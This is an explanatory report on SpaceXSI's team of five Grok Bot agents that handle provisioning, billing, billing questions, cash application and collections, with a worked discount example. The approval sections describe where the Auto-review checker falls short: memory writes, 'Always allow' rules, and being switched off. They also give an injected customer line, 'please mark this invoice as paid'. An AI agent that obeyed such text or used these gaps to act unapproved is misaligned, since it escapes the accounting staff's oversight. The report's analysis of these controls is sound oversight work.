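# SpaceXSI's accounting team of five Grok Bots

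## What is a Grok Bot, and which company built this accounting team?

On 16 November 2026 SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, announced that it was giving accounting jobs to five AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out many-step tasks with software tools. SpaceXSI built the five with its own agent product, Grok Bot. In *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot*, Annay (Paul) Bains, Will Smerdon and Erin Jenks (2026) write that each bot is responsible for an entire process, works independently, and involves staff when something needs human judgment or approval. They add that the bots let them handle more work without headcount rising at the same rate. Bains is apparently the "Paul" to whom one of the bots reports on the department's organisation chart. In the text, they write that the company is "starting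 to assign" these jobs. This wording is a better guide to how far the change had gone by mid-November than the line under the title, which describes five bots that already own a job each.

SpaceXSI also uses the post to sell Grok Bot. Buttons for downloading the app and contacting the sales team are directly under the title, and the post is one of a series in which the company's departments describe how they use the product. SpaceXSI (2026) published one about customer support on 22 September, and Wang, Robertson and colleagues (2026) published *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* on 27 October. The writers know the work at first hand, but they also have good reason to pick the examples that went well.

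### Order-to-cash

The five bots cover what accountants call order-to-cash, the work from a signed customer contract to money received and recorded. Suppose a firm signs a one-year contract for 200 users of a software service, payable every quarter. The seller has to open an account with 200 places and the right features, which is called provisioning. Each quarter it sends an invoice at the agreed price, and it answers the customer who asks why the total differs from last time. When a bank transfer arrives, perhaps covering two invoices and a few dollars short, the seller works out which invoices it pays. This is called cash application. Collections is the job of chasing money that doesn't arrive. SpaceXSI has one bot each for provisioning, billing, billing questions, cash application and collections.

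A mistake at one step can cause problems at later ones. For example, opening an account with 250 places when the contract allows 200 can lead to a wrong invoice, then a dispute, then a late payment, and the person chasing that payment may have no idea what caused the delay.

Billing at SpaceXSI is less regular than a fixed quarterly fee. SpaceX AI's job advertisement *Accountant, Revenue* lists subscriptions, enterprise agreements and usage-based billing for the Grok API. An API lets one program use another. In this case, customers' software uses SpaceXSI's language models, and customers pay for the amount used. The sum due therefore changes from bill to bill, and the customer cannot check it against the contract alone.

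### From xAI to SpaceXSI

The business has had three names in a year. It began as xAI, Musk's separate AI company, which developed the Grok language models and chatbot. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026. The second name, SpaceXAI, was in use by May, when *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026) described a "SpaceXAI division" in charge of Grok.

On 4 October 2026 Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, the company's third name, after President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (SI), as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Musk gave no date for the change, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). The new name also appears on older pages. The company's customer support post is dated 22 September but uses the name SpaceXSI throughout, so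 somebody almost certainly edited the text later. Parts of a SpaceXSI post may therefore be newer than its date.

SpaceXSI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, GRC Fintech & Financial Services* (2026) says the company's work ranges from its Colossus supercomputers and Grok models to applications such as Grok Bot. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceXSI's revenue rose from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and attributes much of the growth to leasing data centre capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. SpaceXSI is a division of SpaceX, which is now a listed company, so its revenue appears in accounts that outside investors read.

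SpaceX also bought Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI tool for programmers. On 8 July, Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), described a new Grok model as the unit's first release since it had gone public and acquired Cursor, but SpaceXSI says Cursor became part of the business on 14 August. An agreement before July and a completion in August would fit both accounts. The two companies were already working together before 14 August. They trained the July model jointly, and Cursor's subscribers were among the first who could use Grok Bot when it went on sale on 11 August.

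Grok Bot runs on Cursor's account system. According to SpaceXSI's product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, it uses Cursor's single sign-on (one company login that opens many services), authentication and privacy mode. Cursor's terms also govern how long data is kept after a user deletes a bot. A finance department that wants to know who can access a Grok Bot and what happens to its data therefore has to check Cursor's arrangements as well as SpaceXSI's.

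### How a Grok Bot works

Grok Bot is the name of both the product and each agent a customer creates in it. InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that the product handles work across ordinary business applications, unlike agents built for programming.

Setting up a Grok Bot takes a few minutes. Following SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*, a person types a name and picks a picture, and then a chat window opens. In the first message, the person explains what the bot is for, which sources it should use, and where it must stop for approval. The person asks the bot to remember all this, then sends a real first task with a clear end point. SpaceXSI distinguishes lasting rules, such as "From now on, never send external messages without approval," from single tasks, such as drafting follow-ups for twelve accounts, which end when the work is done.

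A personal bot's lasting rules are stored in its memory, a set of notes that carries over between conversations. The software adds notes without asking first, and not every addition appears in the chat. A personal bot has no screen for viewing the notes, so the user has to ask the bot what it has stored. SpaceXSI warns that memory is no substitute for an authoritative source and tells users to keep facts that change in the system they come from. In billing, that would mean looking up a customer's price in the contract each time. An example on the product page doesn't fit this advice well. When a user mentions that a customer called Acme only signs annual contracts, the bot saves the remark, and the user then gets a suggestion to make annual renewal Acme's default, which they can decline. The note is useful, but it will be out of date if Acme starts accepting other terms.

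The bot works on a cloud computer with a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands). The computer keeps its files and logins between tasks and continues working when the user's laptop is closed. SpaceXSI's pages differ on how many bots use one computer. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), the release for large customers, says each bot runs on its own. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*, the user documentation, says a person's bots share one. The documentation is newer and more specific, and it warns that the shared computer does not isolate files and sign-ins between bots, which would make no sense if each bot had its own computer. A password entered for one bot may therefore be accessible to the same person's other bots. The company does promise to isolate each user's work from that of other users.

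A new bot has no access to any account until someone signs it in. It can then use the account through a plugin, a ready-made connection that lets it read and change records directly in an application such as the sales database Salesforce. It can also open the website in its browser, read the page, and click and type as a person would. SpaceXSI advertised this second method at the launch, and The Next Web, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*, called it the product's selling point. In practice it is the fallback, since Cursor describes plugins where they are available and "computer use for everything else".

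Both routes matter to an accounts department, because its main ledger may well have a connection while a customer's payment portal may offer only a web page. The screen route breaks more easily, since a portal's owner can move a button or rename a column at any time, and SpaceXSI tells users to retest their automated work after such a change. In *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (2026), Flavio Copes, a programmer who is not involved in making the product, recommends a plugin when one exists, an API or typed commands for repeated work, and normal code for deterministic jobs, where the same input should always give the same output. A fair amount of accounting is deterministic, such as adding up an invoice or matching a payment that quotes the right invoice number for the right amount. A language model is useful for the less tidy work, such as handling a contract with an unusual clause or a payment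 with no reference.

Once a bot has done a task well, the user can save the method. SpaceXSI's *Skills and routines* defines a skill as a reusable set of instructions for a task, and a routine as what tells one bot when to run a piece of work. A good skill covers the inputs, the order of the steps, how to check the result and which actions need approval. The user can dictate or demonstrate it. In a demonstration, the software records up to ten minutes of the screen and turns the recording into a draft skill. The user should then add rules for failures and exceptions, because a single example rarely includes any. A routine starts at set times or after an event, such as an incoming email or Slack message. For instance, an accountant might write a skill for matching bank receipts to open invoices and a routine that runs it every weekday at eight in the morning.

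The company advises doing a task once, making it reliable, saving it as a skill, and only then automating it. This caution is sensible because a routine's "Test" button performs real work, which a new user could easily miss. Testing an invoicing routine on live data may send invoices if the routine has no approval step before sending.

A bot can have up to 50 routines. Each routine's scheduled runs must be at least five minutes apart, and the app keeps the 20 most recent run records for each routine. That covers four weeks for a routine that runs once every weekday, but only 100 minutes for one that runs every five minutes. Looking back over a quarter would require another record, and the enterprise version has separate audit controls.

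Bots can also pass work to one another by message. The receiving bot starts up, does its part and may reply later, and the user can see the exchange in the conversation. SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate* recommends a single owner for each stage, because parallel handoffs create duplicate work. The company's *Work with Grok Bot*, which dates from the time of the launch, similarly advises giving one bot an outcome from end to end and adding a second only when the work has a stable specialist role. Order-to-cash suits this advice well because companies divided it into specialist jobs long before software agents existed, and the accounting team keeps those divisions.

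### What a Team Bot adds

An ordinary Grok Bot belongs to one person, so it is poorly suited to handling a department's billing. The five accounting bots are Team Bots, which a whole team shares. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) lists four things that each one combines. Context consists of files, instructions and skills. Plugins connect the bot to applications, through either each colleague's own login or a shared one. Credentials give it access to outside services that have no plugin. Memories store what it has learned from its work.

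The choice between individual and common logins affects what people can do through the bot. With individual logins, the bot can presumably do in an application only what the colleague asking could do there. A common login gives everyone allowed to use the bot the same access through it, including people who never had an account in that application.

SpaceXSI controls a Team Bot's standing instructions more tightly than a personal bot's. Only the Team Bot's owner or a designated manager can edit its written description, and one of them must approve what it learns from other colleagues before that becomes shared team knowledge. Each person's conversations with the bot stay private, and the bot keeps separate context and memories for each user. Two billing clerks could therefore give the same bot conflicting instructions about the same customer without seeing each other's. Working in a Slack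 channel avoids this, since everyone in the channel can read the requests and replies.

Wang and colleagues describe how such a group formed in the sales department. Individual salespeople first built their own bots, and the department then gathered the best of these into Team Bots modelled on existing roles. The people who know each job best help to build and maintain them. Quote Bot prepares prices and order forms, and Deal Bot helps staff review unusual contract terms. Some of the contracts that reach the accounting bots have probably already passed through these two, so a mistake in a contract may have come from a bot.

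### A product three months old

Grok Bot started as an internal prototype. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (11 August 2026), offered a beta (test) version to the company's higher-paying subscribers. It mentioned that one of the company's own bots was already processing invoices that the company had received by email and had to pay. The accounting team announced in November instead handles money that customers owe.

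The enterprise release followed on 3 September and Team Bots on 28 September. Osmonbekov reported that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts the product had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, twice the September figure. Version 1.0 ended the beta on 2 November, and with it the company put more emphasis on bots that act unprompted. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) describes bots that recognise work that needs doing and offer to take it on, while the product page describes bots that "get started before anyone asks". The difference is small when a bot drafts a meeting summary, but it matters when a bot sends a customer an unexpected invoice.

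The accounting post appeared exactly seven weeks after Team Bots went on the market and two weeks after version 1.0 did. The accounting staff may have had both earlier, given how the product began. Still, seven weeks is a short time for accounting work. It includes two month-ends and, if customers have 30 days to pay, little more than one full round from invoice to payment or first reminder.

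## What does each of the five bots do?

Bains and colleagues gave each of the five Team Bots one "carefully scoped responsibility" and a place on the accounting department's organisation chart. Paul manages Provisioning Bot. The Billing Lead is responsible for the bot that prepares invoices and for Billing Support Bot, which answers billing questions. The Collections and Support Lead is responsible for the two bots that match and chase payments. If a customer refuses to pay an invoice because the amount looks wrong, both leads may have to deal with it.

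The department is young. SpaceX AI advertised for an accountant to help build its revenue accounting function "from the ground up", so the bots probably joined while people were still deciding how to do the work.

SpaceXSI's *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement* shows how the company defines a bot's job. It includes the instructions for a bot that looks for savings in procurement, the department that buys goods and services, with blanks for other firms to fill in. The instructions list the systems that hold spending, contracts and usage data, name the person who makes all final decisions, and separate what the bot may always do from what needs permission and what it must never do. They also put a weak piece of work next to a strong one to show the bot what standard to aim for. Billing Bot's instructions would presumably cover the same topics, with customer contracts in place of supplier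 contracts.

The table below lists each bot's reporting line and the usual inputs and results of its job. The last two columns describe ordinary accounting practice, so SpaceXSI's arrangements may differ.

| Bot | Reports to | What the job usually works from | What the job usually produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning Bot | Paul | Signed contract, order form, customer's details | A new, changed or closed account |
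| Billing Bot | Billing Lead | Contract, account record, usage figures, customer's purchase order | An invoice |
| Billing Support Bot | Billing Lead | Customer's question, invoice, contract, payment history | An answer, or a request to correct the invoice |
| Cash Applications Bot | Collections and Support Lead | Bank and card receipts, customer's payment notes, unpaid invoices | Payments recorded against invoices, and a list of differences |
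| Collections Bot | Collections and Support Lead | Overdue invoices, earlier messages, open disputes | Reminders, payment plans, cases for a manager |

### Provisioning Bot

Provisioning Bot checks contracts and sets up or closes customer accounts, according to Bains and colleagues. By the time the bot receives a contract, the sales department has already recorded much of the same information. Wang and colleagues say that Account Intel Bot helps keep Salesforce up to date and that Quote Bot prepares order forms with CPQ ("configure, price, quote") tools, which calculate a price from the options a customer chooses. The number of users may therefore appear in a Salesforce record, an order form and a signed contract. If the numbers differ, the one in the signed contract normally applies, unless the two sides have since amended the contract.

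Companies have long automated the routine part of this job. Zapier's *Create client records and provision service accounts fast* describes a sequence that starts when a customer signs a contract. The software extracts the contract's identifier, updates the customer's record, and creates entries for billing, time and support. Zapier, which sells tools for linking business applications, says this lets a company welcome a customer and send an invoice on the same day.

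Difficult cases usually come from the contract or the customer's history. A contract may give different dates for the signature and the start of service, and the customer may not manage to log in until some days after both, so someone has to decide when the paid period began. A customer may also already have a trial account that its staff are using, and opening a second account would leave their work in the first. Customers who pay by usage can run up a large bill before the first invoice, so the seller may want to set a spending limit when it opens the account.

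This kind of limit is partly a credit decision about how much a customer may owe before paying. *Nuvo Launches Accounts Receivable Suite* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a product that treats credit as a separate job, alongside onboarding, payments, collections and cash application. None of SpaceXSI's five bots has credit in its name, but the decision affects all of them, because a seller that gives a new customer 30 days to pay is in effect lending it money.

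Closing an account can do more harm than opening one. A paying customer loses the service if the seller closes the account too early, and may keep using it without being billed if the seller leaves the account open after the contract ends. The person or bot closing the account has to check whether the contract renews automatically, whether the customer gave notice in time, and whether the customer still needs to retrieve its data.

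Many changes to a customer's account happen between its opening and closing. SpaceXSI's procurement bot found that 43 paid seats in a product the company buys had gone unused for 90 days, and it sent the names for review. The seller would then receive a request to remove up to 43 seats from the account. Its provisioning staff would have to check whether the contract allows a reduction before renewal, then change the account on the right date and make sure billing uses the new number from that date.

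### Billing Bot

Billing Bot verifies contract details and generates invoices. Provisioning Bot also checks contracts, so each one should be checked twice. The second check is much more useful if Billing Bot reads the signed contract rather than the account record that Provisioning Bot created, because Billing Bot would repeat any mistake in that record.

The amount of checking depends on the type of sale. For a plain subscription, the bill is a price multiplied by the number of users. An enterprise agreement may add a discount, a free first month, or a price that falls once the customer has bought a certain amount. Usage-based billing also requires a reliable count of what the customer used and the right price for each unit. An error in any of these can produce an invoice that looks normal.

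An invented example shows how the calculation works. A customer buys 100 seats, or places for individual users, at $120 a month each, and the service starts on 10 September. A full month costs 100 × $120 = $12,000. September has 30 days, and the customer has the service for 21 of them, counting both the 10th and the 30th. The first invoice is:

$12,000 × 21/30 = $8,400

This sum depends on the contract's wording. If the contract sets the daily price at 1/365 of the annual price, the same 21 days cost $144,000 × 21/365, or $8,284.93. If charges begin the day after the start date, the customer owes for 20 days, which is $8,000 by the monthly method. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, so Billing has to use the one the two sides agreed to.

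Suppose the contract also gives the customer a 10% discount, perhaps in an appendix, and billing misses it. The customer owes $7,560, but the invoice is for $8,400. Comparing the invoice with the customer's account would not reveal the mistake, since both show 100 seats and the same start date. Someone would have to recheck the price terms in the contract.

Other companies are automating this job too. *Ramp launches receivables tool to track incoming cash* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product from the finance software company Ramp that turns contracts and purchase orders into draft invoices. A purchase order is the customer's document authorising a purchase, and large customers often refuse to pay an invoice that lacks its number. Bacudo notes that finance teams often still do this work across contracts, purchase orders, email chains, spreadsheets and bank records, and that the scattered information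 can delay the invoice. A seller that has calculated the amount correctly can therefore still bill late because it is waiting for the purchase order number.

Rules on invoices also differ between countries. According to Microsoft's *Credit and Cash Collections*, invoicing remains highly manual in some regions because of local requirements. Microsoft's finance team in India built a flow in Power Automate, the company's tool for automating routine steps, to issue invoices on time and in line with local rules. Fixed steps work well for yes-or-no requirements, such as whether an invoice includes a tax number. Billing requires judgment more for interpreting unusual terms and noticing that a contract is unclear before the invoice goes out.

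### Billing Support Bot

Billing Support Bot answers billing questions. In most companies, many of these are simple. Coda's *Accouting*, an undated outline of tasks that software robots can do for an accounts department, includes answering requests for a copy of an invoice. Customers also ask when a payment is due, or ask for a different address on the next bill. The answer is usually already in a record, and the main precaution is to check that the person asking is entitled to see it.

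Questions about the amount are harder, because the customer may be right. In the invented example, the customer might ask why the invoice is for $8,400 instead of the expected $7,560. Someone who looks only at the invoice will see 100 seats at $120 for 21 of 30 days and wrongly reply that the total is correct. The discount is in the contract, so an accurate answer requires going back to the contract, as SpaceXSI recommends for any decision with serious consequences.

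When the customer is right, the seller normally issues a credit note, a document that reduces what the customer owes, in this case by $840. The seller must also correct the price in its billing system, or October's invoice will be for $12,000 when the customer owes $10,800. At SpaceXSI, one bot answers customers' questions and another prepares invoices, so the correction has to get from the first to the second. This is easier because both bots report to the Billing Lead.

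When a customer's usage-based bill doubles, the customer may have found a new use for the service, or one of its programs may have sent the same request repeatedly over a weekend. The seller can show the usage by day and by account but may not know the reason for it. If the cause is a fault in the customer's own program, the charge is correct under the contract, but the seller may still forgive part of it to keep a good customer. Most accounts departments leave that commercial decision to someone with the authority to waive charges.

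### Cash Applications Bot

Cash application begins when money reaches the seller's bank. The Coda outline also calls this work "cash posting" and "payment application". The robot it describes reads images of cheques, bank transfers and card transactions, and applies the payments to the customer's open invoices. It also handles refunds, part payments and credit notes, and flags discrepancies for a person. The outline is a weak source, but its list matches ordinary practice.

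A payment is hard to match to invoices when the bank record contains only a name and a sum. The name may belong to a parent company that pays for several subsidiaries, or the customer may have emailed the list of invoices separately. A bank may also have deducted a fee from an international transfer, leaving the payment $20 short. Many companies let staff write off such differences below a small limit, because finding the reason would cost more than the missing amount.

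A payment that nobody can match to an invoice stays on the books as "unapplied". The seller has the money, but the invoice still looks unpaid, and the customer may receive a reminder for a bill it has already paid.

In the invented example, the customer knows about its discount and pays $7,560 against the invoice for $8,400. Cash application finds that $840 is missing, which is too much to write off as a bank fee. The amount is exactly 10% of the invoice, which suggests a discount. But ten seats for those 21 days also cost exactly that much (10 × $120 × 21/30 = $840), so the customer may have paid for only the 90 of its 100 seats that it could use. Or it may have withheld a 10% tax required by its government. The payment alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The contract would show the discount, the account would show the number of seats, and a tax certificate from the customer would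 explain the tax.

Cash application therefore has to label the difference as well as calculate it. If it records the $840 as a dispute, someone looks for the cause. Otherwise the $840 stays in the books as an unpaid balance, becomes overdue on the due date, and the customer goes on the collections list.

### Collections Bot

Collections Bot has the last job in the chain. Traditional automation does this job with a fixed routine, and Thoughtful AI's *Collections* lists the steps of one from an older generation of software robots. The software logs in to the accounting system, gets a list of all invoices 90 days past due, and checks which letter the customer last received. It then sends the next letter or passes the case to a collection agency, adds a note to the invoice, and updates a log of results and exceptions.

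The routine has no step for finding out why the customer has not paid. In the invented example, the software would find a balance of $840 and send a letter about it. The customer has paid everything it owes, so it would probably ignore the letter or send an irritated reply. If billing keeps missing the discount and the customer keeps paying the right amount, the false debt will grow by $1,200 a month in October and November. After November's bill, the customer will appear to owe $3,240 and to have paid every invoice short, so a collector who sees only the balance will take it for a bad payer.

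Human collectors spend much of their time looking for the missing explanation. An employee at Microsoft, which has more than 1,000 collectors around the world, said they had to search several systems to find all of a customer's invoices and what other teams had discussed with the customer. Ian Mackey of SciComm Media, a Ramp customer, told Bacudo's publication that before using Ramp's product, a single late payment could mean 20 or 30 emails back and forth. Mackey was speaking in support of a product launch, but the number seems believable for a disputed bill.

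Late payment is also so common that a company can't tell much about a customer from it alone. Ramp cited figures showing that 43% of the value of invoices between American businesses was overdue last year. Some of those customers were short of money, while others had lost the invoice, were waiting for a manager's signature, or disagreed with the amount. A reminder is enough for a lost invoice. A customer in financial trouble may need a payment plan, and one that disputes the amount needs an answer from billing before collections contacts it again.

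A collector also has to decide how hard to press, based on the customer's value and the timing. A stern letter a week before a large renewal may cost more than the debt. Cursor's *Use cases* describes a related bot that ranks customers by risk using their product usage, support complaints and renewal dates. Cursor recommends writing the thresholds into the bot's description so that the results stay consistent from week to week. A collections bot would benefit from a similar written rule, such as one that stops reminders whenever a customer has an open billing question. Without it, the bot could treat two customers in the same position quite differently.

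The most severe measure is to suspend the service, which brings the work back to provisioning because someone has to restrict the account. In the invented case, a company that had paid correctly for three months would lose access to the product because of one missed line in a contract.

### Why five bots and not one?

SpaceXSI advises users to divide work of this kind among several bots. A single bot could in principle do all five jobs, and it would have each customer's whole history in one place, so nobody would need to message it about a discount. In SpaceXSI's *Use Cases*, a user starts with one bot as a general assistant. When the user notices a recurring task, such as matching invoices, the company recommends giving it to "a Bot with that single job", so that the bot builds up the context to do it well. The user combines several bots into a team only after that.

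On 27 November 2026, Musk made the related argument that an overloaded bot drops tasks. This would fit what is known about language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A bot with five jobs would have to fit five sets of rules and unfinished cases from all five jobs within that limit. For example, an instruction about the tone of payment reminders would take up room while the bot was calculating an invoice, even though it is of no use for that task.

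The division also has practical advantages for the staff. The Billing Lead can improve Billing Bot without changing how reminders go out, and can test it on old contracts whose correct invoices are known. If Collections Bot starts writing to the wrong customers, its lead can stop it while invoices continue to go out. Each bot also needs access to fewer systems. The separation limits how much one faulty instruction can affect, but whether it protects the company against fraud depends on the company's financial controls.

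SpaceXSI divides procurement work between bots too. Its savings bot, Haggle Bot, compares prices for office supplies across four shops and drafts a request for a better price. Amazon Bot, which is logged in to the company's Amazon account, then places the order. SpaceXSI recommends such handoffs when one bot manages a source system and another the finished product. Provisioning and billing fit this fairly well, since one job maintains the account and the other produces an invoice from it.

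However, any handoff can lose information. Each bot has its own memory, so a discount mentioned in a conversation with Billing Support Bot is not automatically available to Collections Bot. Bots can send only text to a group chat, so a bot must send the image of a cheque directly to the bot that will inspect it. A handoff also requires a bot that is acting for one particular person, so a department that shares its bots has to consider whose request starts each handoff. SpaceXSI suggests using a group chat when people need to see the handoff.

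Another way to connect the bots' work is to keep the facts in one shared system. Nuvo sells its product as one connected system for every job from onboarding to cash application, and Ramp also keeps invoices, reminders and payments in one place. Separate bots can work from a shared record just as separate employees do. If Billing Support Bot enters the disputed $840 in the accounting system, Collections Bot can find it there before writing to the customer, even if the two never exchange a message.

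In SpaceXSI's own example of an accounting team, three bots work on the month-end close, when accountants complete the books for the month. One matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, and another compares expense reports with receipts. As a further safeguard, the third bot's only job is to list every mismatch for a person to sign off. Each of the five order-to-cash bots instead brings its own difficult cases to the staff. A missed discount could then reach the Billing Lead as a customer's question and the Collections and Support Lead as a short payment, and the two would have to talk to each other to realise that both cases involved the same $840.

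## When does a bot hand work to a person?

According to the line under the accounting post's title, the bots involve a person only when the work needs judgment. In the text below it, Bains and colleagues widen this to "human judgment or approval". Approval has little to do with how hard a case is. A company may want a manager to approve every refund above $1,000, even obviously correct ones.

A bot can stop for a person because its instructions tell it to, for example by requiring it to ask the Billing Lead before issuing any credit note. The Grok Bot software can also intercept an action and request permission. Or the language model may detect that a case is unclear, for example because a contract gives two start dates. The word "judgment" in the post sounds like this last kind of stop, while "approval" fits a written rule or a software check. SpaceXAI made a similar promise for the whole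 product in August, writing that after a few tasks bots "know when to ping versus keep going".

A written rule covers only the situations its author thought of. A software check can detect that a bot is about to send an email, but it may be unable to detect that the attached invoice uses the wrong price. The bot's own uncertainty could flag problems that nobody predicted, provided the model detects them.

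### Rules written in advance

Users set a Grok Bot's limits in ordinary language. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* gives a marketing example in which the user asks the bot to draft a budget change but not to make it or message the agency. The bot must show the current value, the proposed value and the expected effect, then ask for approval. A similar rule for credit notes could require the bot to show the old total, the new total and the contract clause that justifies the change. The Billing Lead could then check that clause instead of reopening the whole case.

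SpaceXSI recommends explicit limits for sending messages, moving money, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms, among other things. Order-to-cash involves several of these every day. Invoicing a customer means sending a message, opening an account grants permissions, and closing one may delete a customer's files. The natural place for a Team Bot's limits is its shared instructions, which SpaceXSI says everyone's work with the bot draws on.

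Accounts departments already give their human staff rules about when to escalate work. SpaceX's job advertisement *Accountant, Ai Operations* says collections staff follow set procedures for collecting money, suspending services and escalating cases. They also answer customers' questions independently when possible and escalate when required, which is close to what the bots supposedly do. *Sr. Accountant, AI Operations*, for a more experienced post, mentions accounts "approaching escalation or suspension thresholds". If a threshold is, say, $5,000 overdue by 60 days, a bot only has to check two numbers. A rule for "when possible" is much harder to write. New employees learn what it means partly by asking colleagues about small doubts, many of which would never be written into a procedure.

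People at SpaceXSI also judge some difficult contracts, with Deal Bot's help, before the accounting bots receive them. Wang and colleagues call these staff the Deal Desk. But approving a clause doesn't settle how to bill it. For example, the Deal Desk may accept a promise of money back for poor service, but someone in billing still has to decide what counts as poor service in a given month and how much to take off the bill.

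### Approval cards and Auto-review

A limit in the instructions works only if the model follows it. Auto-review is a separate check made each time a bot is about to run a command, use a connected application or operate its computer. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, Auto-review can let the action proceed, require approval or deny it. The newer approvals page describes only the first two outcomes, but it also mentions built-in safety checks that apply whatever rules the user has set, which may be what denies actions outright.

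When an action needs approval, a card in the chat shows the proposed action and its details. Some cards include a warning that the action can't be undone or will share data outside the chat. The user can usually allow the action once, always allow it, or deny it. After a denial, the bot doesn't try that action again or ask about it until the user sends another message.

"Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions run without asking. A clerk who has approved thirty correct payment reminders has an obvious reason to choose it for the next one. After that, similar reminders go out without a card unless Auto-review stops them for another reason. Auto-review relies on a language model and can misjudge an action, so SpaceXSI tells customers to use it in addition to narrow access rights and explicit approval limits.

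Users can also write their own rules, up to 20 that allow an action and up to 20 that require the bot to ask first. If both kinds match the same action, the bot asks. Once a user has 20 allow rules, pressing "Always allow" again replaces the oldest one. This errs on the safe side, since losing an allow rule can only make the bot ask more often.

Auto-review takes account of what the user asked for, but it doesn't treat text from an email or web page as the user's request. This is important for a bot that reads customers' messages, because a customer, or someone pretending to be one, could write "please mark this invoice as paid". Auto-review should not treat that sentence as permission.

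How long a card stays open depends on what started the work. If it was a chat message, the card stays open until the user answers it or sends a new message. If it was a routine or an incoming message, the card expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't happen. For example, if a billing routine asks for approval at 2 a.m., the card expires at 2:30 and the invoice is still unsent when the staff arrive. That is better than sending a wrong invoice, but a department that relies on approvals would do better to schedule its routines for office hours.

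On a Team Bot, each colleague answers the cards for their own requests. If a clerk asks Billing Bot for a credit note, the card goes to the clerk, not the Billing Lead. The clerk's approval confirms only that the clerk wants the action, so a company that also wants the lead's consent has to add that step elsewhere, for example in its accounting software.

The check also has gaps. It covers typed commands, application use, work on the bot's computer, changes to automated tasks and delegation to other agents. According to SpaceXSI, it does not review every side effect, and the exceptions include memory writes and most settings changes. If a clerk wrongly mentions that a customer has 60 days to pay, the bot may save this in its memory for that clerk without any card appearing. Auto-review may then fail to flag a late reminder weeks afterward.

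Denying a bot's request for approval does not reverse work it has already done. Suppose a bot reduces a customer's account from 100 seats to 80 and then asks permission to email a confirmation. Denying the request stops the email, but the account still has 80 seats. A cautious rule would require approval before the bot first changes the account, not just before it emails the customer.

Auto-review is on by default, but users can normally switch it off, which lets their bots act without this check. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can force it to stay on and impose common rules on the whole team. They can then loosen these settings for a particular group but not tighten them. A company that wants stricter rules for accounting than for marketing therefore has to apply the strict rules to everyone and relax them for marketing. Only Enterprise customers can restrict which websites the bots'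 computers reach. Without that restriction, a bot can still open an application's website even if the application's plugin is blocked.

### Passwords and payment checks

Some steps go to a person even when the work is simple. To log in to a website, a bot first looks for a saved login, then tries a connected password manager, and finally asks the user to fill in a secure form. The software enters the password on the page without showing it to the language model. If the website requires something a form can't supply, such as single sign-on, a passkey or a bank's card verification, the user takes control of the bot's computer, completes the step and returns control to the bot.

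An accounts department would run into identity checks at banks and at the payment portals of large customers. The person proves who they are but may not look at the invoice, so these checks do little to catch mistakes. If a payment card is saved with the product, the bot can often use it at checkout without separate approval for each payment. SpaceXSI tells users who want to approve every payment not to save the card. The five accounting bots would rarely need a card because they collect money, unlike a bot that buys supplies.

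### What can "end to end" mean?

SpaceXSI's advice to customers sounds more cautious than its accounting post. In every example in its product guide, the bot stops for a person's review, and SpaceXSI tells users to require approval before a bot sends, publishes or buys anything, or changes a live system. The guide's invoice bot may draft notes about mismatched invoices but must not approve or pay anything. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* gives the same advice about "consequential external actions".

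An invoice has no effect until the customer receives it, and much of Collections Bot's work is sending reminders. If SpaceXSI's accountants followed this advice exactly, the bot would prepare each draft and a person would approve it. At one minute per invoice, a department with 500 invoices a month would spend more than eight hours approving them. This would still take much less time than preparing the invoices by hand, but people would be involved in every invoice, not only those that need judgment.

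The product enforces part of this advice for email that a bot sends from its own address. If a routine or an incoming message prompted the email, it waits as a draft until someone presses Send. An email with an attachment that Auto-review can't fully read also waits, even if a user asked for it in chat. Someone would therefore have to press Send on each reminder from a collections bot that starts work by itself every morning, and on each reply from a support bot to a customer's email.

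However, many accounting programs can send invoices and reminders themselves. A bot that clicks "send" in one of these is using an application, so the rule about its own email address would presumably not apply. Auto-review could then let the message go out without a person's approval. A bot could therefore handle the work from contract to sent invoice, but only if the department chooses a route with fewer points where the bot must stop for a person.

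Either the accounting team gives its bots more freedom than the company recommends to customers, or people routinely approve more than the post's subtitle suggests. A mixture seems most likely, in which the bots have standing permission to handle plain renewals and people approve new or unusual invoices. "End to end" would then be accurate for some invoices, while for others the bots would only do the preparation.

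### How customer support gave its bot more freedom

SpaceXSI has described how its customer support department moved from close supervision to more independent work. The team first connected Grok Bot to Plain, which it uses for customer requests, and Linear, which tracks faults and other issues. The bot handled each request as if it were responsible for it, but could write only internal notes. A person had to approve every action that changed something instead of just reading it. Before any customer was affected, staff could see whether the bot had understood the problem and proposed a sensible next step.

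As the results became more reliable, the team added traces and evaluations to every run. A trace records each step the bot took, and an evaluation measures the result against a standard. When something went wrong, staff could find the step where the bot made the mistake and correct it. These checks let people review the bot's work afterward, so they can rely less on giving permission beforehand.

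This is a sensible order that an accounts department could copy. During one month-end, Billing Bot could prepare every invoice while staff did the same work as usual, and staff could then compare the two sets line by line. Cursor advises testing a saved method on a second input before automating it. Two examples may be enough for a weekly summary, but they are far too few for billing, because a problem may not appear until the fortieth contract.

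The team also learns about mistakes sooner in support than in billing. A customer who gets a useless answer usually writes back within a day or two, but one whose invoice is $500 too low may never mention it. To evaluate invoices, somebody therefore has to work out the correct amount independently.

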